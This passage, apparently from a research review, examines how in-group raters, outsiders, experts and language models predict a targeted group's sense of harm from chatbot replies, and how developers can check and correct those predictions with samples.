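Differences in what raters were asked may explain much of the conflict between these studies. Out-group raters gave higher scores than in-group raters most clearly in ModelCitizens, where raters were asked about harm to the group. When raters gave their own view, in-group raters more often gave the higher scores. DIVE's raters also predicted more harm to others than they reported for themselves. People outside a group may be less upset than its members but overestimate how upset the members are.

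None of these studies tested this explanation by asking the same out-group raters both questions about the same posts. Changing the question alone might not reverse either result, because the posts also differed. A language model wrote the ModelCitizens posts, while Phutane and colleagues found many of theirs through disabled people's complaints.

Recruitment could also create a gap between the two groups' ratings that has little to do with group membership. In Sap and colleagues' first study, Black raters gave the prejudiced posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5, and white raters gave them 3.59. Race accounted for about 1% of the variation between raters, while raters' scores on a scale of racist beliefs accounted for about 26% (a correlation of −0.51 with the offensiveness ratings).

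Suppose liberals of every race score a post 4 and conservatives score it 3. If 80% of the out-group raters and 50% of the in-group raters are liberal, the averages are 3.8 and 3.5. The out-group seems more sensitive only because the researcher recruited more liberals for it. Suvarna and colleagues don't report matching the two groups by politics, so a political difference between them could have contributed to the amplified harm.

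Other differences between the raters could have narrowed the gap. About 97% of the Black in-group raters in ModelCitizens and 93% of the women were Christian. Giorgi and colleagues found that religious raters tended to label more posts as hate than others did, and atheists fewer. If the same was true in ModelCitizens, a less religious in-group might have given even lower scores, widening the gap.

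The choice of cut-off can change which group labels more posts toxic. Suppose in-group raters give three posts average scores of 1, 3 and 5, and out-group raters give them 3.2, 3.4 and 3.6. If scores above 3 count as toxic, the out-group labels all three posts toxic and the in-group labels only one, giving two cases of amplified harm. If only scores above 4 count, the in-group still labels one post toxic but the out-group labels none, giving one case of missed harm.

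Suvarna and colleagues chose 3 as the cut-off because it gave the highest agreement between raters. For Black people, LGBTQ+ people, women and Asians, the original scores differed in the same direction as the labels, so the cut-off didn't create those gaps. The cut-off is also unlikely to explain the gap in Weidinger and colleagues' study. Their in-group raters chose "definitely broken" more often and "definitely not broken" less often, so they would still be more severe if the cut-off were moved to either end of the scale.

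### What a gap between the groups cannot show

A rater who reports only his own view hasn't predicted anyone else's, so disagreement with the targeted group doesn't show that he misjudged its members. Suppose a chatbot jokes about headscarves, and Muslim users give the joke an average harm score of 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. A non-Muslim rater who scores it 1 himself but predicts 3.5 for Muslim users has predicted their average to within half a point.

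| Answer | His score | Muslim users' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own view | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| His prediction | 3.5 | 3 | +0.5 |

An outsider could see much less harm in an output than the targeted group does, yet slightly overestimate the harm to the group when asked to predict it. Both results would be correct, but only the second would measure his bias in predicting harm to others.

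Sap and colleagues' white raters scored prejudiced posts slightly lower than Black raters did, but they might have predicted Black raters' average exactly if asked. The raters in Goyal and colleagues' study might also have predicted the targeted groups' ratings if asked, but the study's definition of toxicity mentioned people leaving a discussion, not African American or LGBTQ people in particular.

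A gap between groups also doesn't show how any particular rater will judge a post. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, warns against inferring an individual's judgments from a group average. It also cites research in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. When a Black rater and a white rater disagree about a post, the cause may be their politics, who each of them imagines wrote it, or inconsistency in one rater's own answers.

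Researchers who compare out-group raters' predictions with the targeted group's mean could test how much raters' assumptions about the author matter. They could tell half of the raters inside the group, and half of those outside it, whether the author belonged to the group. If the bias were smaller among the raters who were told, different assumptions about the author would have caused part of it.

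## How to choose raters and correct their predictions

A developer who wants to know how a reply affects a group can ask members of the group, a mixed pool of raters, outsiders who predict the group's reaction, or experts. Asking members is the most direct method, but it is expensive and makes the targets of abuse read more of it. If a developer can't ask members about every reply, it can ask them about a sample and use their answers to correct other people's predictions.

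### Four kinds of rater

| Who rates | Cost | Main source of error | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the affected group, for themselves | High, especially for small groups | Too few members, or an unusual selection of them | Members read abuse aimed at them |
| A mixed pool, for themselves | Low | Other raters outnumber the group | Members read abuse and can still lose the vote |
| Outsiders, predicting the group's reaction | Low, plus the cost of checking a sample | Biases that outsiders share | Members read only the sample |
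| Experts | High per rating | Experts apply different standards | Members read nothing but have no say |

A mixed pool of raters can represent the public well but provide almost no information about a small group. If one person in ten belongs to the group, 59% of randomly chosen five-person pools (0.9⁵) will include no one from it. A developer can avoid this by recruiting a fixed number of raters from each group, as Rastogi and colleagues did for DIVE, and reporting each group's average separately.

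The burden on members of targeted groups grows quickly with the size of a dataset. Suvarna and colleagues collected three in-group ratings for each of the 6,822 items in ModelCitizens, or about 20,000 in total. Since 40% of the items are labeled toxic, about 8,000 of those ratings required someone to read toxic material about their own group. Suvarna and colleagues gave these raters a guide to mental health resources and paid them at least $16 an hour.

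Rastogi and colleagues paid $22.50 for a task that took 37 minutes on average, or about $36 an hour. Their form showed the prompt first and hid the image until the rater chose to see it, and raters could skip an image or leave the study. Other developers could easily copy these measures, and they should also pay for skipped items so that raters don't have to choose between being paid and avoiding a slur.

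### Why experts may not agree

Experts know things that other raters don't, such as which replies could endanger a suicidal user, but they may disagree about how to score those replies. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the rating guide and discussing their differences. They then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, the severity of any potential harm and how clearly the chatbot explained its limits.

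Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies rather than from the raters. It ranged from 0.087 for explaining limits to 0.295 for active listening, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. By the Spearman–Brown formula used earlier, a developer would have to average the scores of 8 psychiatrists to reach 0.75 for active listening, and 32 for explaining limits.

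Interviews showed why the psychiatrists disagreed about limits. One gave high scores only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of the replies a 2. Another was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to offer therapy. Their average scores were 2.13 and 3.82, and the midpoint would represent neither view.

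Jafari and colleagues argue that such differences come from clinical philosophies that more training wouldn't reconcile. This is plausible for replies about suicidal thoughts, where the psychiatrists disagreed more than they did on replies about attention disorders. It is less convincing for ratings of how a chatbot explains its limits, because a developer can decide whether its chatbot must say it is an AI and put the rule in the rating guide.

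The study doesn't show how well psychiatrists predict the hurt users feel, because no users rated the replies. It is also unclear which psychiatrist saw the most harm, because Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score for every quality but later treat high harm scores as a sign of more harm.

Experts in content rules can be stricter or more lenient than other raters. In the comparison described earlier, in-house experts called far more chatbot conversations unsafe than ordinary raters did. But Rastogi and colleagues found that raters trained in safety policy often judged images safe that DIVE's raters found harmful, particularly images that showed bias rather than sex or violence.

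The choice of images exaggerated this result. For 44% of the images in the original collection, everyone who judged the image, including all five policy raters, had called it unsafe. Rastogi and colleagues wanted disputed images for DIVE, so these clear cases make up only 5.5% of it. Policy raters would probably have missed a smaller share of the harmful images in the original collection.

### How much the choice of raters changes the labels

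Rastogi and colleagues used DIVE to simulate a developer who hires five raters. For each image, they drew five ratings from one demographic group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and checked whether only one average was high enough for the image to count as unsafe. They repeated this 100 times and counted the images that the two sets classified differently in at least half of the draws.

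The choice of raters mattered most for the 450 images that concerned bias. South Asian, Latinx and Black pools each flagged 24 to 28 of these images (about 5% to 6%) that pools of other raters marked safe. White pools missed 17 that other raters flagged. In each category, pools of women flagged 9 to 14 images that pools of men didn't.

Some of these differences could be due to chance, and repeating the draw 100 times wouldn't reveal it. DIVE contains about 32 ratings per image, so each of the five ethnic groups supplied only about six. Drawing five of the six selects almost the same people every time. Suppose 40% of every group would call an image unsafe. There is an 18% chance that at least four of the six South Asian raters will call it unsafe, in which case every draw of five will have a majority who do. Draws from the other raters will usually have a majority who call it safe, so the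 simulation will probably count the image as one that only South Asian raters would catch, even though the same share of every group would call it unsafe.

Suvarna and colleagues tested whether the choice of raters affects a trained classifier. They trained the same language model on in-group labels, out-group labels or the majority vote of both, then scored each version against in-group labels on 669 items not used in training. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

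| Labels used for training | Accuracy | Items correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 64.3% | 430 |
| Out-group | 72.3% | 484 |
| Mixed | 74.9% | 501 |
| In-group | 75.2% | 503 |

The two-item difference between in-group and mixed labels is far too small to show that either is better. In-group labels beat out-group labels by 19 items, but whether this is more than chance depends on how many items only one of the two models got right, which Suvarna and colleagues don't report. If only the in-group model was right on 49 items and only the out-group model was right on 30, McNemar's test gives 19²/79, or 4.6, which is above the usual significance threshold of 3.84. If the numbers were 79 and 60, it gives 19²/139, or 2.6, which is below it.

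The test also accounts only for variation from the choice of items. Retraining the same model from a different random starting point could change its accuracy, and Suvarna and colleagues report only one result for each set of labels. Scoring against in-group labels makes sense if the aim is to match the targeted group, but it favours the model trained on in-group labels. Even so, out-group labels produced 54 extra correct answers, compared with 73 for in-group labels. A developer with few in-group raters might therefore do better to use them to test a classifier than to label all of its training data.

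A developer can also try to estimate what absent group members would have said. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) trained one model to identify the group a comment targets and another to predict how a rater with particular demographics and opinions would rate the comment's offensiveness. A model given no information about the raters missed the target group's average score by 0.76 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding the raters' demographics and opinions reduced the error to 0.59 points.

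An error of 0.59 points is still large enough to reverse many labels, and the first model identified exactly the right target groups for only 58 of 100 comments. Part of the error must come from the benchmark, because each comment had only five raters and the target group's "average" will often have been the opinion of one or two people. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using the predictions to find comments on which the group may disagree with the majority, then asking the group's members about them. They warn against replacing those members with a model.

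### Whether demographics are a good basis for selection

People in the same demographic group disagree with each other nearly as much as they disagree with everyone else. In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans rated the harmfulness of 150 requests that a user might send to a chatbot. Raters' demographics and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27%.

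Li and colleagues found that raters with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm scores, and more educated raters gave lower ones. They left race out of their main model because it added too little to the predictions. The study asked how harmful each request was in general, not how it would affect a particular group, so race may still matter when a chatbot stereotypes a racial group.

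Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, found similarly small effects in three datasets of chatbot conversations and online comments. No single characteristic, such as age or gender, explained more than 6.2% of the variation between raters of the same item. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

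But a characteristic can explain very little of this variation even when the group means differ considerably. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men find a reply offensive, and a pool contains equal numbers of each. Half of the pool finds it offensive, so the variance of the yes-or-no answers is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each gender's mean is 0.1 from the overall mean, so the variance between the genders is 0.1² = 0.01. Gender therefore explains only 4% of the variation, although most women would call the reply offensive and most men wouldn't. Two women would agree 52% of the time, and a woman and a man 48% of the time.

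Demographics are therefore a poor way to choose one person to represent a group, but a developer still needs them to measure the group's average. A developer would learn little about women by hiring one, but would probably find the 20-point gap by hiring 50 women and 50 men. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in their models' predictions. Demographic information hardly helped predict individual raters' responses, but it improved estimates of how a group or the whole pool would respond, because individual quirks largely cancel in an average.

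How much demographics matter also varies with the task. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) found in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* that raters' demographics predicted ratings of toxicity and offensiveness better than ratings of chatbot safety. The safety ratings came from DICES, whose form mixes harm with matters such as brand promotion, and there is little reason for raters' ethnicity or age to affect whether they notice a brand name.

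Age, gender and ethnicity also leave out differences between countries. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) grouped raters in eight datasets by the typical values of their countries, such as how religious and traditional people there are. In six datasets, adding this information to demographics improved predictions of raters' scores. On average, it explained only about 5% of the remaining variation between raters. DIVE, whose raters all lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, was one of the two exceptions.

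Saakyan and colleagues then divided countries into four cultural groups and looked for items that only one of the four would consider unsafe. These made up roughly 10% of the items in most of the datasets they could test, and a developer that hired no raters from the relevant group might wrongly label them safe. The 10% figure is rough because it falls to about 3% under a stricter definition and because an item can qualify on the ratings of very few people. Under their formula, an item qualifies if two of three raters from one cultural group call it unsafe and only 5 of 15 from another do.

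Saakyan and colleagues recommend recruiting raters across cultures as well as demographics, using the country where a rater has lived longest, or was born, as a proxy for culture. A developer whose chatbot is used worldwide has good reason to follow this advice. But to learn how Korean Americans react to a stereotype, it matters more to recruit Korean Americans of different ages, incomes and politics.

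Attitudes may predict ratings better than demographics do, as racist beliefs did in the study by Sap and colleagues. Fleisig and colleagues found that race, social media use and whether a rater thinks toxic comments are a problem predicted individual ratings as accurately as a full set of demographic questions did. But if a developer hired only people who think toxic comments are a problem, it would probably get higher scores and learn nothing about the group as a whole. Attitudes are more useful for checking that a sample has the same mix of views as the group, or for weighting the sample's answers if it doesn't.

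Asking fewer personal questions also protects raters. In the data that Fleisig and colleagues used, over 91% of the distinct sets of survey answers each belonged to only one rater, so anyone who knew enough about a rater could identify that person in the data. Fleisig and colleagues add that members of a persecuted group may not be safe identifying themselves. Predictions may be the only option for such a group.

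### How to word the question

A question about other people's reactions should state who is reacting, to what, and when. A developer could ask this about the chatbot's introduction of the Korean American accountant: "A workplace chatbot wrote this line to introduce a new colleague. Out of 100 Asian American adults introduced this way, how many would feel hurt when they first read it?"

If the question names a group, the developer knows whose answers to check the predictions against. The DIVE form's wording, "any other people", doesn't identify a group. But naming a group can distort predictions, as in the football and election experiments, so the developer still has to compare them with the group's own answers. Asking for a number out of 100 lets raters report that a group is divided, without the small errors that answer bands cause.

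Raters should report their own reaction in answer to a separate question, so that the developer knows whose reaction each answer describes and can measure projection. Since the first answer may influence the second, half the raters should get the questions in the opposite order.

Raters also need the context that a real reader would have, such as the user's request and the earlier conversation. Group members should see the same material, because a prediction about a line in a friendly exchange can't be checked against their reactions to the line alone. Context doesn't guarantee that raters and group members will agree, as ModelCitizens showed using conversations.

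DIVE's form let raters answer "unsure" and explain that they lacked the relevant cultural background. A developer could send items that many outsiders mark "unsure" to members of the relevant cultural group. Treating "unsure" as "safe" would hide the cases in which outsiders know they can't judge.

Telling raters to put themselves in the other person's place may not improve their predictions. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) tested this instruction in 25 experiments, reported in *Perspective mistaking*, and concluded that it doesn't improve people's predictions of what others think and feel. They also concluded that understanding another person requires getting their perspective, for instance by asking them, rather than just imagining it.

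Eyal and colleagues point out that some earlier experiments confused being less self-centred with being more accurate. Suppose a rater would feel a hurt of 1 and the group mean is 3. Any instruction that makes him rely less on his own feelings will probably raise his prediction towards 3, even if he has learned nothing about the group. If the group mean were 1, the same instruction would make him less accurate.

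*Through a Looking Glass Darkly* also recommends asking people directly as the most widely effective way to improve accuracy. It adds that people largely cannot tell when their method of understanding someone is effective. A rater's confidence is therefore a poor reason to trust a prediction.

If raters can't talk to the group, the closest substitute would be to see how its members rated similar replies and why. The examples would need to cover each type of content in the assignment, since what raters learn about one type may not carry over to another.

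### How to correct predictions with a sample

Suppose outsiders have predicted what share of Asian Americans would find each of 5,000 chatbot replies hurtful. The developer chooses 50 of the replies at random and asks 20 Asian Americans about each. On these 50 replies, the predictions average 0.15 below the group mean, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error of the average difference is

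0.20 / √50 = 0.028

With 50 items, a 95% interval extends about 2.01 standard errors in each direction, so the shortfall is

0.15 ± 2.01 × 0.028, or about 0.09 to 0.21

The interval doesn't include zero, so the predictions are very probably too low on average. The developer's best simple correction is to add 0.15 to the other 4,950 predictions. Estimating this correction required 1,000 ratings from Asian Americans, whereas asking 20 people about every reply would have required 100,000.

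The correction removes the average error but not the errors on individual replies. It reduces the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) from √(0.15² + 0.20²), or 0.25, to about 0.20. Some of the remaining error comes from having only 20 group members per reply. If the group mean is near 0.60, this sampling error has a standard deviation of √(0.24/20), or 0.11. Subtracting its variance leaves a typical error of about 0.17 from the predictors themselves.

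The interval is only valid for replies and raters like those in the sample. If the developer had checked the 50 replies that looked worst, the correction might be wrong for milder ones. If the same five people made all the predictions, the interval estimates only how far those five underpredict, and it may not hold for their replacements. A developer who changes the raters, the question or the type of content should draw a new sample.

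Adding a constant works badly when raters stay too close to the middle of the scale. If they move every estimate 30% of the way towards 0.5, they predict 0.78 for a reply that hurts 90% of the group and 0.22 for one that hurts 10%. The two errors cancel, so the average bias is zero and the constant correction does nothing. The developer can instead fit a straight line to the sample:

group mean = a + b × prediction

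In this example b is 1.43 and a is −0.21, which turns 0.78 back into 0.90 and 0.22 into 0.10. With real data the line will partly fit chance differences, so the developer should test it on replies that weren't used to fit it. The formula can't help if raters don't know which replies hurt more, because it only stretches or shifts their predictions.

### Why each group needs its own correction

One correction for all groups fails when raters underpredict harm for some and overpredict it for others. Suppose half the replies concern Asian Americans and half concern LGBTQ+ people, and outsiders predict 0.15 too low for Asian Americans and 0.10 too high for LGBTQ+ people. These errors are in the same directions as the gaps in ModelCitizens. On average, the predictions are 0.025 too low.

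| Correction | Error left for Asian Americans | Error left for LGBTQ+ people |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15 | +0.10 |
| Add the overall 0.025 to every prediction | −0.125 | +0.125 |
| Add 0.15 to every prediction | 0 | +0.25 |
| Add 0.15 for Asian Americans, subtract 0.10 for LGBTQ+ people | 0 | 0 |

The overall correction removes only the average error, as it did for the rater who misjudged poor and wealthy users. Applying the correction for Asian Americans to everyone makes the error for LGBTQ+ people two and a half times as large.

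Correcting each group separately requires checking enough replies for each one. A correction removes the squared bias but adds the expected squared error of the bias estimate, which is the variance of the differences divided by the number of replies checked. On average, it therefore helps only if the true bias is larger than the estimate's standard error. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.20, the bias must exceed about 0.03 when the developer checks 50 replies for the group, or about 0.08 when it checks six.

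If a developer divided 50 replies among eight groups, each group would get about six. The 95% interval for each group would then extend 0.21 in both directions, too wide to distinguish a bias of 0.15 from none. Checking 50 replies for each group takes 400 replies and, with 20 group members rating each one, 8,000 ratings. If that is too expensive, the developer should start with the groups that its system's replies mention most often. For the other groups, leaving the predictions uncorrected and marking them as unchecked is safer than borrowing a correction from another group.

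## Using language models to predict a group's reaction

A developer can also ask a language model how a group would react to a reply. This is quick and cheap, and nobody has to read abuse about their own group. The model's answer is a prediction, so researchers can check it against the group mean, as they would an outsider's. Some models have predicted group means better than individual people did, but their accuracy depends on the model, the wording of the request and the group.

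### How models compared with people

Amin and colleagues gave language models the 120 comments from Duan and colleagues' study and asked what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would call each one toxic. The models received the same definitions as the human predictors but none of the groups' ratings. The models ranged from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4.

For all three groups, a single estimate from the GPT models in the main comparison had a lower mean squared error than one person's prediction, even when that person belonged to the group. The models also had a smaller bias, and some of them overpredicted where people underpredicted.

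One model estimate of women's reactions was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings, which can still be far off. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, the average of three women's yes-or-no ratings is typically off by √(0.24/3), or 28 percentage points, and the average of five is off by 22. If 90% find it toxic, the typical errors are 17 and 13 points. These figures are a rough guide to the models' errors, because Amin and colleagues averaged over all the comments.

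The comparison slightly favoured the models because they could answer with any whole percentage, while people chose from bands. The human results for non-binary people are also based on only about 3.5 predictions per comment, compared with about eight each for women and men.

Using a different model could reverse the result. Larger models usually did better, but some mid-sized models beat larger ones from another company. Adding definitions of toxicity and of each point on the scale to the prompt generally made OpenAI's open models more accurate, but adding three comments with their true percentages made GPT-5.1 less accurate.

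### Why a model can beat a member of the group

When a woman says whether she finds a comment toxic, she reports her own reaction, and she may be entirely right about it. But her answer is a poor estimate of the percentage of women who find the comment toxic, because it can only be 0% or 100%, while a language model can output a figure in between.

As shown earlier, one member's yes-or-no rating has an expected squared error of f(1 − f), where f is the true share of the group that would say yes. A model does better on a comment if its squared bias plus the variance of its answers is less than f(1 − f). The table compares one member's rating with a model that is always wrong by 15 percentage points.

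| Share of the group that finds the comment toxic | Squared error of one member's rating | Squared error of the model | Members needed to match the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.0225 | 11 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 4 |
| 98% | 0.0196 | 0.0225 | 1 |

The model's advantage over a single direct rating is large when the group is divided and disappears when nearly everyone agrees. A person who predicts a percentage has the same advantage, so it isn't specific to the model.

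Models also beat individual human predictors partly because their answers vary little. Amin and colleagues traced this low variation to post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful outputs. They compared the same models' predictions about women before and after this stage.

| Model | Size of average bias, before | After | Variance, before | After |
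|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) | 0.009 | 0.098 | 0.033 | 0.001 |
| Ministral 3 (14 billion parameters) | 0.017 | 0.092 | 0.008 | 0.0005 |

Post-training made the answers far more consistent but moved them further from the truth on average. Post-trained models still had lower total error on a single estimate. Amin and colleagues think safety training may push toxicity estimates upwards, as a cautious human rater might rate higher to protect the group. Their comparison can't isolate that cause.

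A post-trained model gives almost the same answer every time, so asking it ten times is hardly better than asking once. A developer could also mistake this consistency for accuracy, as a manager could when Democrats and Independents agree about Republicans. Averaging answers from different companies' models reduced the error modestly, but the average was often still less accurate than the best single model.

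### When reasoning makes the estimate worse

Many models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Doing so usually helps with mathematics, but it made some of Amin and colleagues' estimates worse.

The model Qwen3 32B predicted that 42% of non-binary people would call a comment containing the phrase "MEN ARE TRASH" toxic, but 89% did. Its written reasoning included the point that non-binary people weren't the target. Amin and colleagues found that, throughout the reasoning they inspected, the models shifted from estimating how many people would object to deciding whether the comment met a definition of toxicity.

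Whether reasoning helped depended on whether a model's predictions were too high or too low without it. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B's predictions for non-binary people averaged 79%, above the actual 63%, and reasoning made them more accurate by lowering them. Qwen3 32B's and GPT-5.4 nano's predictions were already too low, at 61% and 59%, and reasoning lowered them further.

The explanation is tentative, because Amin and colleagues inspected the reasoning informally and a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. But Hu and colleagues also found little benefit from reasoning in SIMBENCH, where models predict how groups answer surveys and behave in experiments. A model scores 100 for a perfect prediction and 0 if it does no better than spreading its prediction evenly over the answer options. Extra reasoning raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 27.8 to 29.0 and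 lowered that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 40.8 to 39.5. A developer should therefore test a model with and without reasoning.

### Narrower groups and differences between groups

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.8, the highest of the 45 models in SIMBENCH, and ten models scored below zero. The top five models did worse when asked about a particular group than about the general population. Naming a gender lowered their scores by an average of 1.2 points, a political affiliation by 5.0 and a level of religious practice by 9.9. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed most, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

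Amin and colleagues tested how well 16 models predict narrower groups' ratings of the chatbot conversations in DICES. All 16 made larger errors as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, then to college-educated Black and Latina women. Part of the increase may come from sampling error in the benchmark. DICES has a little over 100 ratings per conversation, so the narrowest group's average must come from far fewer people, and any sampling error in that average is included in each model's measured error.

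Sampling error can't be the full explanation, though, because narrowing the group sometimes improved the predictions. Several models predicted the reactions of Gen Z men with no more than a high school education better than those of Gen Z people in general. So a group's size doesn't reliably indicate how well a model will predict its reactions. DICES contains no human predictions, so these results don't show whether people would have predicted the narrow groups' reactions better than the models did.

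A model can predict each group's average fairly well without predicting which comments divide the groups. Amin and colleagues tested models on this the same way they tested human predictors. When the groups were women and men, the best model reached a correlation of 0.34, about the same as human predictors. When the groups were men and non-binary people, three of the models reached only 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.31 for human predictors.

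Amin and colleagues call this a genuine human advantage and report p-values of 0.020 to 0.030 for the three models. Those values match one-sided tests on 120 comments, and two-sided tests would give about 0.04 to 0.06. Since the study compared 19 models with people, a few differences of this size could be due to chance. The result is a good reason to check predictions about non-binary people separately, but it doesn't prove that people make these predictions better than models do.

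### Models as judges of harm

Other studies compared models' labels with those of the people concerned and found weaker results. Suvarna and colleagues measured how often existing systems matched in-group raters' labels on 669 items from ModelCitizens.

| System | All test items | Posts within a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 58.6% | 57.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 63.6% | 61.1% |
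| Llama Guard 3 | 68.7% | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 67.9% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.2% | 65.2% |
| o4-mini | 69.7% | 65.2% |

The top three rows are moderation systems and the others are general-purpose models. About 40% of the items in ModelCitizens are toxic, so a program that labeled every item non-toxic would be right about 60% of the time, slightly more often than Perspective.

However, people outside the targeted groups didn't do much better than the best models. Their labels matched in-group labels on 72.5% of the full dataset, compared with 69.7% for o4-mini on the test set. Because the test set is small, o4-mini's figure has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so there is no clear difference between the two.

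As with the majority votes in VOICED, even a perfect predictor would have scored well below 100%. If 60% of a group finds a post toxic, a majority of three randomly chosen members will call it toxic only 65% of the time. These scores are therefore compatible with Amin and colleagues' more favourable results. They don't show whether the systems missed harm or exaggerated it.

o4-mini's accuracy ranged from 58.8% on posts about Latino people to 74.6% on posts about Black people. With roughly 84 test items per group, each figure could be off by about 10 points.

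Rastogi and colleagues tested a small model from Google's Gemma family (4 billion parameters) on the images in DIVE. They gave it the human raters' instructions and measured the rank correlation between its scores and the raters' (0 means no relation and 1 means the same ranking). The correlation was 0.02 without demographic information. It rose to 0.23 when they told the model to represent the viewpoint of a particular group, such as Asian women of Generation X. Adding examples of ratings made no further difference.

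The correlation was similar for every ethnicity, age group and gender, so any instruction to take a human viewpoint might have produced the same improvement. Giving the model the wrong group's description would test this. If the correlation stayed near 0.23, the improvement wouldn't depend on information about the group.

Two image safety classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, often failed to flag images that DIVE's raters found harmfully biased. The two classifiers and the human policy raters all marked the same 307 of the 450 images in the bias category as safe. A developer who used a classifier to check the policy raters' work would have found no disagreement on those images.

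An early test of predictions about particular groups is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, Weerasooriya and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, that it was a registered Democrat, Republican or Independent and asked it to judge comments from VOICED on another party's behalf. Its answers agreed more with the majority vote of nine older offensive-speech classifiers than with people. But the model answered a different question from the human raters. The prompt asked whether the text was intended to offend the other party, while the raters predicted how offensive that party's members would find it.

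### What happens when a model is given an identity

Amin and colleagues argue that models have an advantage over outsiders because they have no social identity to project onto a group, but a prompt can give them one. In *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) told four open models from 2024 that they were, for example, a white person. The models then rated how strongly the narrators felt in 6,050 short accounts of emotional events, such as feeling sad after job rejections. The prompts presented the same accounts as coming from narrators of different races, nationalities and religions.

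Models generally predicted stronger emotions when their assigned identity matched the narrator's. With the simplest prompt, Llama 3.1 8B gave scores 1.73 standard deviations higher when the races matched, or about 27 points on the 100-point scale. Prompts that told the model to keep strictly to its identity widened the gap. Across all prompts and types of identity, the gap averaged 2.11 standard deviations for the 8B model but only 0.13 for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, which sometimes showed the reverse pattern for religion.

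How sad a narrator felt doesn't depend on who is guessing, so some of the predictions must be wrong. But Hou and colleagues didn't compare the predictions with the narrators' own ratings of their feelings, so we can't tell which ones.

The safest approach is to ask a model what share of a group would be hurt, without assigning it a persona. Amin and colleagues did this, and they cite research in which models were more accurate when describing a group's opinions than when role-playing its members.

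### Why the group still has to be consulted

A developer can't know how accurate a model is for a group without asking the group. A model that matched three to five women's ratings on toxic comments might do much worse on chatbot replies about Korean Americans.

An accurate average also leaves out much of what a group's members could tell a developer. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024), Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested four models in studies with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. They found that the models misrepresented the groups and portrayed their members as more alike than they are. A model might correctly estimate that the line about the accountant would hurt 40% of Asian Americans but give the same bland explanation for all of them.

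Post-training may contribute to this flattening. Hu and colleagues found that post-training improved models' predictions on questions where people mostly agreed but worsened them where people were most divided. Harm ratings are often divided, and a developer needs to know when a minority of the group is badly hurt.

Members can also point out that a question asks about the wrong harm. Asked how hurt they would feel by the line, some Asian Americans might answer that it wouldn't hurt them but would make colleagues take the accountant's work for granted. A model asked for a percentage returns only that, so the developer wouldn't learn that the form left out the main problem.

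In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues distinguish the risk that a model's answers are invalid from the risk that it does an injustice to groups, as sources of knowledge, by misrepresenting them. Better predictions reduce both risks, but they don't give the group a say in decisions about it. Amin and colleagues accept that in high-stakes cases the people affected may need to take part even when a model's estimate is statistically better. The mistakes listed in *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* include treating a model as the average human and treating its output as human evidence.

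### How to check a model before using it

The arithmetic showing that a prediction can be more accurate than one member's rating applies to any model, but researchers have to measure the size of each new model's errors. The ModelCitizens, DIVE and SIMBENCH results come from models available by 2025, and Hou and colleagues' results come from models released in 2024. Even GPT-5.4 is no longer the newest model. Newer models may well predict better, since scores in SIMBENCH rose with model size, and Amin and colleagues warn that their findings about reasoning may not last.

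A developer can check a model's predictions with the same kind of sample used to correct human predictions. It might have 50 randomly chosen replies per group, each rated by 20 members of that group. The ratings should be new, because published ones may have been in the model's training data. The developer should choose the model, prompt and reasoning setting before looking at the ratings, or choose them using half of the sample and test them on the other half.

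For each group, the developer then calculates the bias and the mean squared error, and subtracts the sampling error in the group's averages from the mean squared error. The average of f(1 − f) divided by the result is the number of direct ratings the model's estimate is worth. In this invented example, the average of f(1 − f) is 0.18 for both groups.

| Group | Bias | Model's mean squared error | Direct ratings it is worth |
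|---|---|---|---|
| Asian Americans | −0.10 | 0.06 | 0.18 / 0.06 = 3 |
| LGBTQ+ people | +0.02 | 0.02 | 0.18 / 0.02 = 9 |

If the developer can afford five members' ratings per reply, it should ask Asian Americans directly and could use the model for LGBTQ+ people. Adding 0.10 to the model's estimates for Asian Americans would reduce the error to 0.05, but the estimates would still be only as accurate as 3.6 ratings. Pooling the groups would hide the problem, because the average error of 0.04 makes the model look almost as accurate as five raters.

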